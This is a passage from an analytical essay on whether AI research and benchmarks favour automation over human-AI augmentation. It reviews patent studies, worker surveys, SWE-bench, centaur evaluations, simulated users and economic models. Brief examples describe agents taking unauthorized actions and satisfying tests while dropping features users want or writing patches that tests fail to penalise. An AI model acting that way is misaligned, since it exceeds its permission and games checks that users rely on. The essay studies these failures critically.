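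Even if the share really fell, the amount of work on human thinking could still have grown. When the share falls from 19.1% to 13.1%, the number of papers on human agency rises if the whole field grows by more than 46%, because 19.1 / 13.1 is about 1.46. The preprint doesn't show whether this happened, because its authors set out to collect the same number of papers from every year.

The corpus also leaves out most of machine learning. A paper that improves a model's mathematical reasoning and never mentions users would not carry the tag for human-computer interaction. The count therefore covers only a community that already studies users. Eighteen papers, sorted by an unchecked program, are weak evidence that this community has shifted its attention to autonomous agents, though such a shift would give critics of AI research reason to worry.

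### What machine-learning researchers present as a merit

Abeba Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), describes a study of papers from the part of the field that this corpus mostly omits. She and her colleagues took 100 highly cited papers published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each, more than 3,500 sentences in total, and noted which values each paper upheld.

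Two people coded the same 40% of the papers, which let the group measure how much the results depended on the reader. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two coders would agree half the time by chance, these two agreed on about 80% of their decisions. This is respectable for a judgement about values, and the classifier study had no such check.

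Performance was the most common value. It appeared in 87% of the papers in the 2021 version of the study, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), which also lists building on prior work, generalisation, efficiency, interpretability and novelty as common values. The article says such a preference could last because researchers who see performance rewarded will choose projects that improve it, and their papers then set the standard for the next group.

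The finding only partly supports the claim of bias, because performance can include how well people do with a system's help. A paper showing that doctors make fewer errors with a diagnostic system would also be coded for performance. Most of the 100 papers probably tested their systems without users, but the code for performance does not record whether they did. The papers were chosen because they were highly cited, so they show what the field admired. That is relevant to a claim about rewards, but only a comparison with rarely cited papers could show that performance earned the citations. The newest papers date from 2019, so the study describes the field before chatbots brought language models to the general public.

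A later paper, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), uses categories that come closer to the question. Three researchers coded 100 abstracts by hand and arrived at ten values, with usability and societal implications listed separately from performance. Readers can therefore distinguish papers that praise a system for being easy to use from those that praise it for being accurate. Usability is still not the same as augmentation, because people may find a tool pleasant and do no better with it. Recording whether anyone used the system when the researchers evaluated it would be simpler and would test the claim of bias more directly. A coder could find this in the methods section, usually without interpreting anybody's values.

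### Patents

Constantinides and Quercia base their argument on patents, which are closer to products than papers are. They report that automation dominates a set of 24,758 AI patents, which they say were classified by whether each emphasised automating tasks or involving people. They cite two earlier studies for this result, but the classification works differently in both.

In *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*, Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2023) compared 17,879 task descriptions from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, with AI patents filed in the United States between 2015 and 2022. They used a language model to turn each task description, and each patent's title and abstract, into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the researchers could find the most similar patent for each task. They counted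 a task as affected by AI if that similarity was in the top 10%. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks counted as affected. Cardiovascular technologists had the highest score, 0.64, with 16 of 25 tasks affected.

This method can rank occupations, but it cannot show how much of the work AI is taking over. The researchers set the threshold so that about a tenth of all tasks count as affected, whatever the patents contain. A match also shows only that a patent and a task concern similar things. For operators of industrial trucks, the closest match was a patent on unloading trucks autonomously, which looks like automation. For orthodontists, it was a system to support treatment planning, which looks like augmentation. Both occupations are among the 20 with the highest scores. Operators of computer-controlled machine tools are also in that group, but the method paired one of their tasks,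 changing a machine's program, with a patent on recording network settings in a blockchain.

Septiandri and colleagues wrote that AI's effect on employment would be limited partly because it augments some of the affected occupations. Their examples were neurologists, software engineers and air traffic controllers. Neurologists and air traffic controllers are both in their top ten, and they did not claim that a high score means replacement. Two of the three researchers later cited the same patents as evidence that automation dominates.

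The later reading has some support. To check the method, the researchers applied it to older patents on robots and software and to American census data from 1980 to 2010. Exposure to robots was associated with a 9% fall in employment and a 4% fall in wages, and exposure to software with falls of 10% and 7%. If AI follows the same pattern, many of the matches will turn out to have been automation. But this is a forecast about jobs, and the patents themselves could still describe tools that people use.

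The other study, *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2025), divides AI patents into disruptive and consolidating ones. A patent is disruptive if later patents cite it without citing the older work it built on, and consolidating if they tend to cite both. The researchers matched each group to tasks much as before. Constantinides and Quercia report that consolidating patents match mainly predictable tasks, while disruptive patents match mental and less predictable ones. Both kinds match mostly tasks that people perform individually rather than together.

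They infer from this that inventors favour replacement over collaboration, but the inference confuses collaboration between people with collaboration between a person and a machine. Someone who performs a task without colleagues may still perform it better with a machine, as when a radiologist reads a scan or a programmer looks for a bug. Licklider was working alone when he recorded how he spent his time, and he wanted a computer as a partner for those same tasks. The result suggests that inventors neglect teamwork between people, which may well be true and worth worrying about, but it doesn't show whether their inventions replace individuals or help them.

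David Autor and colleagues distinguished automation from augmentation in *New Frontiers* (2024), a study of new kinds of work in the United States from 1940 to 2018. They counted a patent as automation if its text resembled a description of an occupation's tasks, because the invention does what the worker does. They counted it as augmentation if its text resembled the job titles in a census index, which reflect what an occupation produces. For instance, a patent on automatic welding would resemble a welder's tasks, while a patent on a new kind of solar panel would resemble the job title of someone who installs them. They found that new job titles appeared mainly in occupations exposed to augmenting inventions, and that demand for labour rose with augmentation and fell with automation.

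These economists count an invention as augmentation if it increases the demand for what an occupation offers, even if it doesn't make anyone think or perform better. Their method still reveals a problem with the AI patent studies. Septiandri and colleagues compared patents only with descriptions of tasks, which is how Autor and colleagues look for automation. By that standard, the AI studies didn't measure augmentation, so they could not have found it to be dominant.

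Constantinides and Quercia also report that AI patents have cited 13.4% of the papers from SIGCHI's venues on human-computer interaction. The figure comes from Cao, Lu and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower*, counted citations in United States patents of every kind up to 2018, so the figure does not measure how much AI inventors use this research. Cao and colleagues also did not think the figure was low.

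| Research | Share of papers cited by patents |
|---|---|
| All science | 1.5% |
| Biomedicine | 7.7% |
| Leading venues across science | 9.7% |
| Natural language processing | 11% |
| All SIGCHI-sponsored venues | 13.4% |
| Four leading venues in human-computer interaction | 20.1% |
| Computer vision, as given by Constantinides and Quercia | 25% |

Cao and colleagues concluded that research on human-computer interaction has had a considerable impact on industry. Patents cited its papers more often than those on natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language and developed much of the basis for today's chatbots. Of the comparisons between fields, this one fits the claim of neglect least. Research on language evidently changed the industry despite its low rate of citation in patents.

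The more detailed results are less encouraging for people who want research on human thinking to influence products. Patents often cite papers about input devices and interaction techniques, and over a twenty-year period they cited between 60% and 80% of the papers from UIST, a conference on interface technology. They rarely cite work on theory or on the social side of computing, partly because nobody can patent a finding about how people learn. The delay between a paper's publication and its citation in a patent averages 10.5 years. A paper from 2024 on how people reason with a chatbot might not appear in a patent until the mid-2030s, so current citation counts cannot show whether industry is ignoring it.

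### What workers want

An unequal count would matter less if people wanted more automation than augmentation. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), a group based at Stanford, surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 about 844 tasks that people do on computers. Participants first talked about their work in a short recorded interview. For each task, they considered how much they enjoyed it and whether they feared for their jobs, and then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted an AI system to do it for them completely.

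The average rating was above 3, the middle of the scale, for 46.1% of the tasks. Workers therefore favoured automating nearly half of the tasks after the researchers had reminded them of the risk to their jobs. The average reached 4 for only about 7% of tasks and was 2 or lower for only about 6%. Ratings also varied by sector. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks had an average above 3. Some of these workers welcomed help with project management but did not want machines to create content for them.

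When participants gave a rating of 3 or more, the most common reason, chosen in 69% of cases, was that automation would free up time for more valuable work. This makes the two aims harder to separate. If software files an analyst's reports and she spends the afternoon on a difficult case, the software has automated a task and may also have augmented her. Whether it has augmented her depends on how she uses the time saved, which a count of automated tasks doesn't measure.

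Shao and colleagues also asked workers how much collaboration between worker and AI system would be needed to complete each task effectively, on five levels from none to essential. The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common in 47 of the 104 occupations. The researchers treat the answers as the level of involvement workers want, but people may think a task needs their attention without wanting to give it.

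The group also asked 52 AI researchers and practitioners to rate what AI systems could then do and how much human involvement each task required. Workers chose more involvement than these experts thought necessary for 47.5% of the tasks. The experts agreed with each other only moderately, scoring 0.54 on what AI could do and 0.51 on the involvement required, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their ratings also describe the systems of early 2025, and what agents can do has changed since.

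The researchers then compared these wishes with investment. They used a language model to match start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a prominent American investor, to the tasks in their survey. They found that 41.0% of the matches were to tasks that workers had little wish to automate, which they call a critical mismatch. But if the border between high and low desire lies at the midpoint of the scale, about 54% of the tasks in their data are on the low side, so these tasks attracted less than their share of the start-ups. The average number of companies per task did not differ significantly between the high-desire and low-desire groups. This evidence suggests that investors are mostly indifferent to what workers want, and it shows little sign that they prefer to automate tasks workers would rather keep.

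The results were better for research on AI agents. The group matched papers to tasks in the same way and found that the papers were concentrated on tasks that workers wanted to automate and that AI could not yet do. This counts against the idea that researchers are working on problems nobody asked them to solve. However, the range of tasks was narrow, and the three with the most papers, over 1,100 each, were all done by computer scientists or programmers. The matching may explain some of this, because one of the three is analysing problems and developing solutions that involve computer hardware and software, which would fit almost any paper about an AI agent.

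These matches identify the task a company or paper is about, but not whether the product replaces the person doing the task or helps them. A coding tool meant to help programmers and one meant to replace them would count the same.

### Studies of people and machines together

Ciancarini and Pareschi's map of chess research is much smaller but sorts studies more strictly. They coded each of their 84 groups of studies by what the researchers had measured, and removed any code based only on a paper's description of its aims. For example, a description of a system's "reasoning" did not count unless someone had tested that reasoning.

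Human players were the most common subject on the map, appearing in 38 of the 84 groups, while conventional chess engines appeared in 37. So chess researchers do study people, including how they think. Ten groups examined reflection, such as judging one's own confidence or deciding when to stop calculating, and eight of them included human players. But only seven groups studied the combination of humans and engines.

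None of those seven involved large language models, which is suggestive but could be luck. If the seven had been scattered over the map at random, there would have been about a 5% chance of this. There may also be an explanation other than bias. In 18 of the 28 groups that did involve such models, researchers were still checking whether the model could keep track of the board and make legal moves. It makes sense to solve that problem before recruiting chess players to work with the model. This is the argument that capability comes first, and it is fairly convincing here.

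Chess is also an odd place to look for partnership between people and AI, because the best programs play far better than any human and a person has little to add to their moves. Studies of complementarity may be more or less scarce in medicine or law. Ciancarini and Pareschi acknowledge that no second person independently coded the whole collection, so another reader might have counted a different number of complementarity studies.

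In AI research as a whole, the number of studies of people working with AI is rising. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) chart the growth in published papers with "human-AI" in the title from 2000 to 2026. They also built AI agents that search for experiments on people working with generative AI, read them and extract the results. The agents examined more than 15,000 records and accepted 420 peer-reviewed papers, each of which had to measure how people performed with and without the AI system. Almost none of these papers had been in the group's 2024 analysis, which dealt mostly with older kinds of AI.

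Hundreds of research teams have recruited participants and measured what they could do with the new systems, even though such studies are slow and expensive. Their work is the best evidence that the boom in generative AI has not completely crowded out research on how people and AI work together.

The chart of titles is less informative than the experiments. "Human-AI" is a fairly new phrase, and researchers may now use it for work they would once have called "decision support" or "human-computer interaction", so part of the rise is probably a change of name. A paper can also have the phrase in its title without studying any human participants. Most importantly, the chart counts only human-AI papers, so their share of the field could still be shrinking.

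Vaccaro and colleagues analysed 451 experiments for augmentation, but only 54 of them, about one in eight, had also tested the AI system alone. Without that test, an experiment cannot measure synergy or show whether the person added anything to what the AI would have done by itself. All 106 experiments in their earlier analysis, from 2024, had included the test. The two collections cover different kinds of AI and come from different search methods, so the drop from 106 to 54 does not prove a decline. But the newer literature has grown mostly through studies that compare people with and without AI.

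## Do benchmarks and training methods leave the person out?

While developers are still building a system, they judge it mostly by benchmarks. In programming, the best known has been SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released in 2023. They collected 2,294 issues (fault reports or feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. For each issue, they kept the patch (the code change) that the project's own programmers had written to resolve it, along with the tests that came with it.

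A system under test receives the text of the issue and a copy of the code from before the original repair. It edits the code and submits a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that the system was not given. Some of them failed before the original repair and passed after it, so they check whether the patch fixes the problem. Others passed both before and after, so they check whether the patch breaks anything else. The issue counts as solved only if every test passes.

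No person takes part after the system receives the issue. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to speed up a slow search page, and the agent does so by removing a feature she cares about. If no test covers that feature, the agent passes. Its score also doesn't depend on whether it let her choose between two designs, whether she needed five minutes or an afternoon to check the patch, or whether she ended up understanding her own code better or worse.

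Benchmark designers have good reasons to keep such matters out. For SWE-bench Verified, a 500-issue version that OpenAI published in 2024, software developers read the issues and discarded those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. This makes the solo score more meaningful, since no system should lose points for failing to guess, but it also removes many of the issues on which a good colleague would have asked a question. Wang and colleagues also point out that about 850 SWE-bench tasks come from a single project, Django, but solving one has no effect on the next, so an agent gains nothing by learning how that project's programmers like to work.

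### Four measures for coding agents

Some of the criticism comes from people who built the solo tests. John Yang and Karthik Narasimhan, who co-wrote the paper by Wang and colleagues, helped create SWE-bench. Each of the paper's four measures compares two things.

| Measure | What a researcher compares |
|---|---|
| Task alignment | The agent's version of the task and the one the user had in mind |
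| Steerability | What the agent does after the user intervenes and what it should have done |
| Verifiability | The user's verdict on the output and the correct verdict |
| Adaptability | The agent's performance after several sessions and its performance at the start |

Each comparison yields a number, so researchers could rank agents by it or train agents to raise it. The numbers need careful interpretation, though. For task alignment, Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the two versions by, for example, the words they share, but "Keep the old file format" and "Do not keep the old file format" share nearly all their words and have opposite meanings.

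Verifiability has a less obvious problem. The formula is

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{A}(s_H, y^*)\right]$$

where $s_H$ is the user's judgement of an output, $y^*$ is the correct judgement, and $\mathcal{A}$ is how well they agree. Suppose an agent is right 90 times out of 100 and its user accepts everything without looking. Her verdicts are correct 90 times, so V = 0.9. Now suppose another agent is right only 60 times, and a careful user accepts all 60 good outputs and catches 30 of the 40 bad ones. V is again 0.9. The measure rises whenever the agent improves, even if nobody checks anything, so researchers would also have to report how many of the faulty outputs users caught.

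Adaptability leaves out what happens to the user. None of the four measures would show whether she had learned something or had been deskilled, so that she could now do less without the agent.

Agents write long patches on SWE-bench Verified, plausibly because the tests don't penalise length. Long patches may be harder to check, but length is only a rough guide, because ten extra lines of comments may save the reader time. A better test of verifiability would give reviewers both long and short patches, with some faults planted in them, and record how much time the reviewers took and how many faults they found.

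Wang and colleagues also reply to the objection that AI will soon take over coding by arguing that many decisions depend on taste, on an organisation's habits or on facts that only one person knows. This is a good reply because it doesn't assume that agents will stay weak, since even a perfect programmer cannot know what a client has not mentioned. They also observe that, alongside autonomous agents, companies keep releasing tools to help programmers review, complete and debug code. That is weaker evidence, since companies sell tools for the work people do today.

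If studies with people cost too much, a benchmark could partly replace them with formulas that software engineers already have for how hard code is to read and maintain. One is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent routes through a program. The benchmark could use such formulas to penalise convoluted patches. But the formulas measure the code rather than a reader's understanding of it, so researchers would still have to check them against real programmers at some point.

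Wang and colleagues warn that ways of interacting with agents may be hard to undo once established, which is an argument against putting capabilities first and leaving product teams to add a suitable interface later. This is a prediction, and the division of labour may do little harm if product teams turn out to be good at learning from their users.

### Data science and scientific research

*Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) surveys evaluations of language models on data science, from cleaning data to building predictive models. Most of the studies it covers test either assistants that follow a person's instructions or agents that work alone, with little in between. The few exceptions include three studies of agents with simulated users and one of assistants that help users clarify what they want from a database. The gap may therefore not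 be specific to programming, where code is so easy to test.

Even tests of AI assistants rarely involve a person. Testini and colleagues classify a benchmark as a test of an assistant when it gives the model prompts in a fixed order, as a person giving instructions might. One such benchmark, ARCADE, consists of 1,082 coding problems in data analysis, including questions like "In which year was the most played game added?" The questions are fixed in advance, so the model's answers cannot change what it is asked next. Testini and colleagues also found that evaluations concentrate on tasks with a set goal and neglect exploratory work, such as finding out what a client needs or what a dataset might be good for. Conversation with a person would probably matter most in this exploratory work.

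Testini and colleagues also find in their survey that many evaluations assume substitution, meaning that a machine takes over a task and does it much as a person would. They object that this overlooks *more* automation, so critics of automation should be careful about quoting them. In their example, nobody automated street lighting by building robots to climb lampposts, because electricity made the climbing unnecessary. They want benchmarks to reward a good result however the system reaches it. Such benchmarks could detect a wider range of solo performance, but they wouldn't by themselves bring a person back into the test.

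Systems for scientific research show a similar pattern. *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026) sorts 19 of them by how a scientist can contribute. In seven, the scientist sets the question and judges the finished product. Four accept comments between phases of the project, four let the scientist shape the plan, and four allow interruptions while the agent is working. The researchers chose the 19 as representative examples, so the proportions are only a rough guide, but the list shows that developers have built systems for closer cooperation.

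### Tests in which people take part

In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) expect centaur evaluations, which test people and AI systems together, to turn development towards augmentation, because developers improve what benchmarks reward. They also think these tests can be more realistic and can measure qualities like interpretability directly. Researchers who test a model alone have to decide in advance what makes an explanation good, whereas in a joint test they can measure whether it helps the person get the answer right.

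A joint score does not guarantee that developers will turn towards augmentation, though. If an AI system becomes so strong that its partner only has to accept its output, the pair will score as well as the system alone, and a developer can top the leaderboard by making the person unnecessary. Researchers can detect this only if they also test the person and the system separately. The cost of these extra tests may be one reason why such benchmarks are scarce. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists Haupt and Brynjolfsson's own centaur evaluations as still in preparation.

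In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026) ran all the necessary conditions for programming. They wrote 45 task templates for software development, machine learning and data science, and produced many versions of each. They started from a basic algorithm and obscured it with unclear requirements, diagrams, undocumented old code or business rules, so that an AI system would struggle to work out what to do. They then added tedious work and unfamiliar software libraries so that a person alone would be slow. The time limit was an hour.

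The 45 participants were students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each did two tasks unaided and two with GitHub Copilot, in an order that varied by participant. Copilot also attempted 450 tasks by itself, with up to 25 automatic retries. In another condition, a researcher helped Copilot recover from procedural failures but did not help it solve the problem.

| Condition | Attempts | Solved | 95% interval |
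|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 90 | 18.9% | 12.1–28.2% |
| AI alone | 450 | 0.7% | 0.2–1.9% |
| AI alone, with procedural help | 450 | 2.9% | 1.7–4.9% |
| Person and AI | 90 | 31.1% | 22.5–41.3% |

Augmentation, the gain over the person working alone, was 12.2 points, and a difference that large would be unlikely if Copilot made no difference (p = 0.007). Synergy, the gain over whichever of the two did better alone, was also 12.2 points, because the person did better alone than Copilot did. On the hardest tasks, success rose from 2 attempts in 30 without Copilot to 7 in 30 with it.

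However, the researchers had chosen the tasks so that AI alone would fail. They kept a template only if a standard model solved at most one of 20 versions and each of several leading models solved at most one of 10. Selecting tasks this way can raise measured synergy, as an invented example shows. Suppose that out of 100 ordinary tasks a person solves 50, an AI system 80 and the pair 78. Synergy is −2 points. If the test includes only the 20 tasks that the AI system failed, and the person solves 4 of these and the pair 7, then the same person and AI system score 20% and 0% alone and 35% together, so synergy is +15 points.

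The near-zero scores mainly show that the filter worked, though Luo and colleagues interpret them as evidence that leading models "hit a wall" in higher-order reasoning. They acknowledge that whether a task needs a person depends on the model, and that better agents will solve some of these tasks alone. The models they used date from July 2025, so some of the tasks may no longer be good tests of collaboration. The study shows that people and AI did better together on some tasks, but it cannot show how common such tasks are in a programmer's week.

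About half the participants (51%) reported adopting a fundamentally different approach, such as another algorithm, because the AI system proposed it. If they remembered correctly, a system that solved fewer than 1% of the tasks alone still supplied many of the important ideas. A developer who saw only the solo score would have judged the system useless for these tasks.

*UpBench* gives people a smaller part. It consists of 322 simple jobs that clients had paid for on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Expert freelancers listed the requirements for each job, marked the AI system's work against them and explained what was wrong, and the system could then try again. One round of feedback raised completion from 39.8% to 51.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 19.6% to 33.5% for GPT-5. Depending on the model, between 18% and 23% of the jobs that had failed were completed after feedback. These gains are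 measured against the first attempt, so a second attempt without feedback might have produced some of them. The feedback also told the system which requirements it had missed, which a real client may not be able to explain.

### Simulated users

Tests with people are slow, so many researchers have a language model play the user. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 as the user in 397 tasks in areas such as customer service, coding and bargaining. Depending on the condition, the simulated user could answer the agent's questions, comment on drafts, or approve and forbid actions. In one task, a customer wanted the cheapest flight on a later day. An agent working alone rebooked him in business class, as on his original ticket. When the agent could ask him questions, it found out that he wanted economy and booked that.

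Across five models, a partnership with the simulated user raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points over full automation, but the gains varied greatly. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, success on research tasks rose from 13.3% to 66.7%, while the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing overall. More involvement was not always better. When the simulated user volunteered information at a fixed moment, the agent solved 27 coding and research tasks that it had failed in the equal partnership, but failed 13 that it had solved.

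The most useful kind of human involvement depended on the task. When a task contained a hidden requirement, letting the agent ask questions recovered 29% of the failures, compared with 17% for comments on its drafts. When the work needed repeated checking, comments recovered 31% and questions 14%. When actions needed permission, only giving the person a right of approval prevented every unauthorized action.

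These results show whether an agent can obtain information and use it. They show less about the value of people, because Wu and colleagues designed many tasks so that the user knew something the agent needed and could otherwise only guess. The benchmark also has no score for a person working alone, so it measures neither augmentation nor synergy. It measures the joint performance of two language models, one of which follows a script to simulate the user. Changing the simulated user's personality moved the success rate by up to 63 points in bargaining and 22 in coding.

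Other studies have found that the choice of simulator alone can change an agent's score. *UserProxyBench* (2026) kept the same GPT-5.5 agent and changed only the model that played its user. The agent's average reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796, a gap that leaderboard readers might easily mistake for a difference between agents. The simulated users' most common fault was revealing information too early. This hardly affected the agent's success rate, so anyone looking only at that rate would have missed it. But it spoils the test, because an agent cannot show that it knows what to ask if the user has already told it everything.

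Simulated users are also too easy to please. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a request for a YouTube channel package with a logo and a banner. One agent delivered the files and another delivered only prompts for making them, yet the simulated user approved of both in similar terms. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found simulated users more polite than real ones and more likely to ask questions. They made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on the hardest. They were especially bad at imitating speakers of African American Vernacular English, so an agent tuned on them could serve some people worse without its developers noticing.

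Researchers studying oversight need to know whether simulated users trust an AI system when real people would. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) compared several language models with published data on how people's reliance on AI changes from one context to another. The best model's estimates of these changes were off by 8.3 percentage points. By the paper's calculation, a repeat of the human study with the same number of people would be off by about 3.5 points.

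Simulated users can detect an agent that never asks questions or that acts without permission, and they can run thousands of such tests overnight. Wang and colleagues hope to make simulated users more varied by basing them on programmers' records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that some would be less clear or less knowledgeable than others. This should help with their excessive politeness, but it would not make them useful for studying deskilling, because they have no skills of their own to lose.

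### What training rewards

Developers use automatic checks to train agents as well as to compare them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes the more successful behaviour more likely. In a simple version of one common method, the signal for each attempt is

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward and $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of all attempts at that task. If four of eight attempts pass the tests, those four get +0.5 and the others −0.5.

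Suppose a request can mean two things, both equally likely, and the hidden tests fit only one of them. An agent that picks a meaning and starts coding passes half the time. Asking first doesn't improve those odds, because the training environment has no user to answer and the agent still has to guess. It does worse if the question uses up time or steps. If a user were there to answer, agents that asked would pass far more often, and the same training method would teach the model to ask. The tendency to work alone therefore comes from what developers put in the environment, not from the training method.

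Emami and colleagues gave an agent built on GPT-5-mini a tool for asking the user questions and encouraged it to seek feedback. It asked only one question over ten research tasks, as this argument would predict. When they instructed it to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions, and its average score was 0.24, compared with 0.39 without the tool. The replies were automatic messages telling it to continue, so the lower score is not evidence about the value of a scientist's advice. Ten tasks and one model are also too little evidence to show that training caused the agent to ask so rarely.

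Chatbots complicate the claim that training leaves people out. To train one on human preferences, developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and in the usual formula the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

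Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Finally, developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Many people's judgements therefore shape how the chatbot behaves, so it is hard to say that this training method leaves the person out.

But the people in this process are judges, like the interrogator in Turing's game, and often have no stake in the request. Even a student, who does have a stake, may prefer a finished solution to a hint that would have taught her more. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, add that a preference between two whole answers is easy to collect but doesn't identify which part of an answer was good. In long joint work, it would not show which question or suggestion had helped. Some researchers have tried to reward the outcome of a whole conversation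 instead, as in CollabLLM, though with simulated users.

Companies can also learn from what their customers do. Wang and colleagues describe how Cursor, a programming tool company, trained its autocomplete feature on programmers' decisions to accept or reject suggestions, more than 400 million a day. The company found that the timing of a suggestion matters as much as its content, which no pass-or-fail benchmark could have revealed. This supports the view that product teams can look after the user while researchers work on capability. But the records have the same weakness as all preference data, since a programmer may accept a suggestion that is wrong or that she doesn't understand. Wang and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of this kind with academic researchers.

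## Does work on automation take the place of work on augmentation?

Developers who train an agent without users may still build something that helps people, and may do so with money that nobody would have spent on augmentation. Several economists still think automation gets too much of the effort. The best-known version of their argument starts with the people whom machines learn to imitate.

### The Turing Trap

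Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that an employer can replace people with a machine that matches their abilities, but if the machine lets people do something new, the employer needs both.

Brynjolfsson thinks replaceable people lose power as well as wages. Someone who controls an asset that a firm needs can demand higher pay and a say in decisions. For most of history, the most useful asset of this kind was knowledge in people's heads, which no employer could own. Once a company turns that knowledge into software, it can own and copy it, and the workers lose their bargaining power. A government could still tax the owners and share out the proceeds, but people whose work nobody needs would have little power to insist on it. He compares this with free trade, whose winners were supposed to compensate the losers and often did not. The trap is a state in which people without power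 have no way to improve their position.

Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation forgoes a great deal of value. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, had automated every job in ancient Greece, including herding, pottery and bloodletting. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and free pottery, but their health and living standards would have stayed far below ours, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. He cites an earlier version of the work by Autor and colleagues, which found that about 60% of people work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

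The history is weaker evidence for his view than he suggests. He takes the more than tenfold rise in median wages since 1820 as a sign that augmentation has mattered far more than automation, and gives the bulldozer as an example of a machine that makes a worker more valuable. But a bulldozer also does the work of many people with shovels. Wages may have risen partly because automation made goods cheap and freed people for other jobs. If so, automation also helped create the new occupations.

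Brynjolfsson writes only briefly about research. He says professors find it tempting to have graduate students reproduce a human ability, because people already doing the task proves that it is possible and useful. He also blames the terms "strong AI", for human-level machines, and "weak AI", for machines that help people. In his view, the first attracted "many of the best and brightest minds". This is the closest he comes to claiming that work on automation crowds out work on augmentation, and he gives no figures for it.

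He proposes removing the extra incentives for automation, including those in the tax code, without slowing technology down. In a note he concedes that substitutes and complements can be hard to tell apart in practice, so he prefers broad measures, such as support for training, over rules about particular technologies. Any research funder who tried to move money from automation to augmentation would face the same difficulty.

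### When automation lowers wages

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have a model that makes the trade-off more exact. They treat production as a range of tasks, of which people do some and machines do the rest. In a simple version, every task receives an equal share of spending, and the wage is

$$W = s \times \frac{Y}{L}$$

where s is the share of tasks that people do and Y/L is output per worker. Automation lowers s, which is the displacement effect, and raises Y/L, which is the productivity effect. New tasks for people raise s again. In the following invented example, software takes over a sixth of the work that people used to do.

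| Situation | Share of tasks done by people | Output per worker per hour | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60% | $100 | $60.00 |
| Automation with a small gain in output | 50% | $110 | $55.00 |
| Automation with a large gain in output | 50% | $130 | $65.00 |
| Small gain, followed by new tasks for people | 55% | $110 | $60.50 |

Output has to rise by more than 20% before automation alone raises the wage. Automation therefore hurts workers most when the machine is only slightly better or cheaper than the workers it replaces. A very productive machine can raise wages even if it takes over the same number of tasks.

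In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that recent technology has automated too much and created too few new tasks, and that AI is continuing in the same direction. Their example of a better direction is education, where software that tracked how each pupil learns could give teachers more individual teaching to do. They also explain how one line of research could hold back another. Because researchers build on each other's work, once one approach is ahead they gain more from improving it than from starting on the alternative, even if the alternative would have been more valuable in the long run. Work on automation would then crowd out work on augmentation. This mechanism is plausible, and Koch and Peterson's history of benchmarking describes something like it, but that does not show how much augmentation research has been lost.

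The latest version of the argument is a policy proposal. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. They sort technological change into five kinds:

- Labour-augmenting technology makes workers more productive at their existing tasks.
- Capital-augmenting technology improves machines at tasks that machines already do.
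- Automating technology moves tasks from people to machines.
- Expertise-levelling technology lets less expert people do work that used to require an expert.
- New task-creating technology gives people work that did not exist before and that calls for new expertise.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider only the last kind unambiguously pro-worker. This is a stricter standard than augmentation. A tool that lets every translator work twice as fast augments translators, but it also reduces the demand for them if customers want only a little more translation.

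They describe AI's potential as a collaborator as "currently underexploited", and blame the incentives of firms and developers, the path dependence just described, and an ideology that favours automation. Their nine policy directions include public investment in AI for health care and education, tax reform, antitrust enforcement and property rights for workers in their own expertise. But they write only that these market failures "may lead" to underinvestment. Even if collaboration has unused potential, that does not show that automation research took the resources needed to develop it.

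### One person's automation, another's augmentation

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, object to judging research by whether it aims to copy a human task. They argue that a machine that automates one task can help people with other tasks and with whole jobs. In their view, the effect on inequality depends on whose tasks the machine takes over. Automating a scarce, well-paid skill can open the work to everyone else. A tool that makes the few experts even better may increase inequality.

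Navigation software can both automate and augment work. London's taxi drivers traditionally spend years memorising the city's streets for an examination called the Knowledge. The software finds routes without their help, so it automates that part of their job. For someone who can drive but does not know London, the same software is augmentation, because it lets her take passengers across the city.

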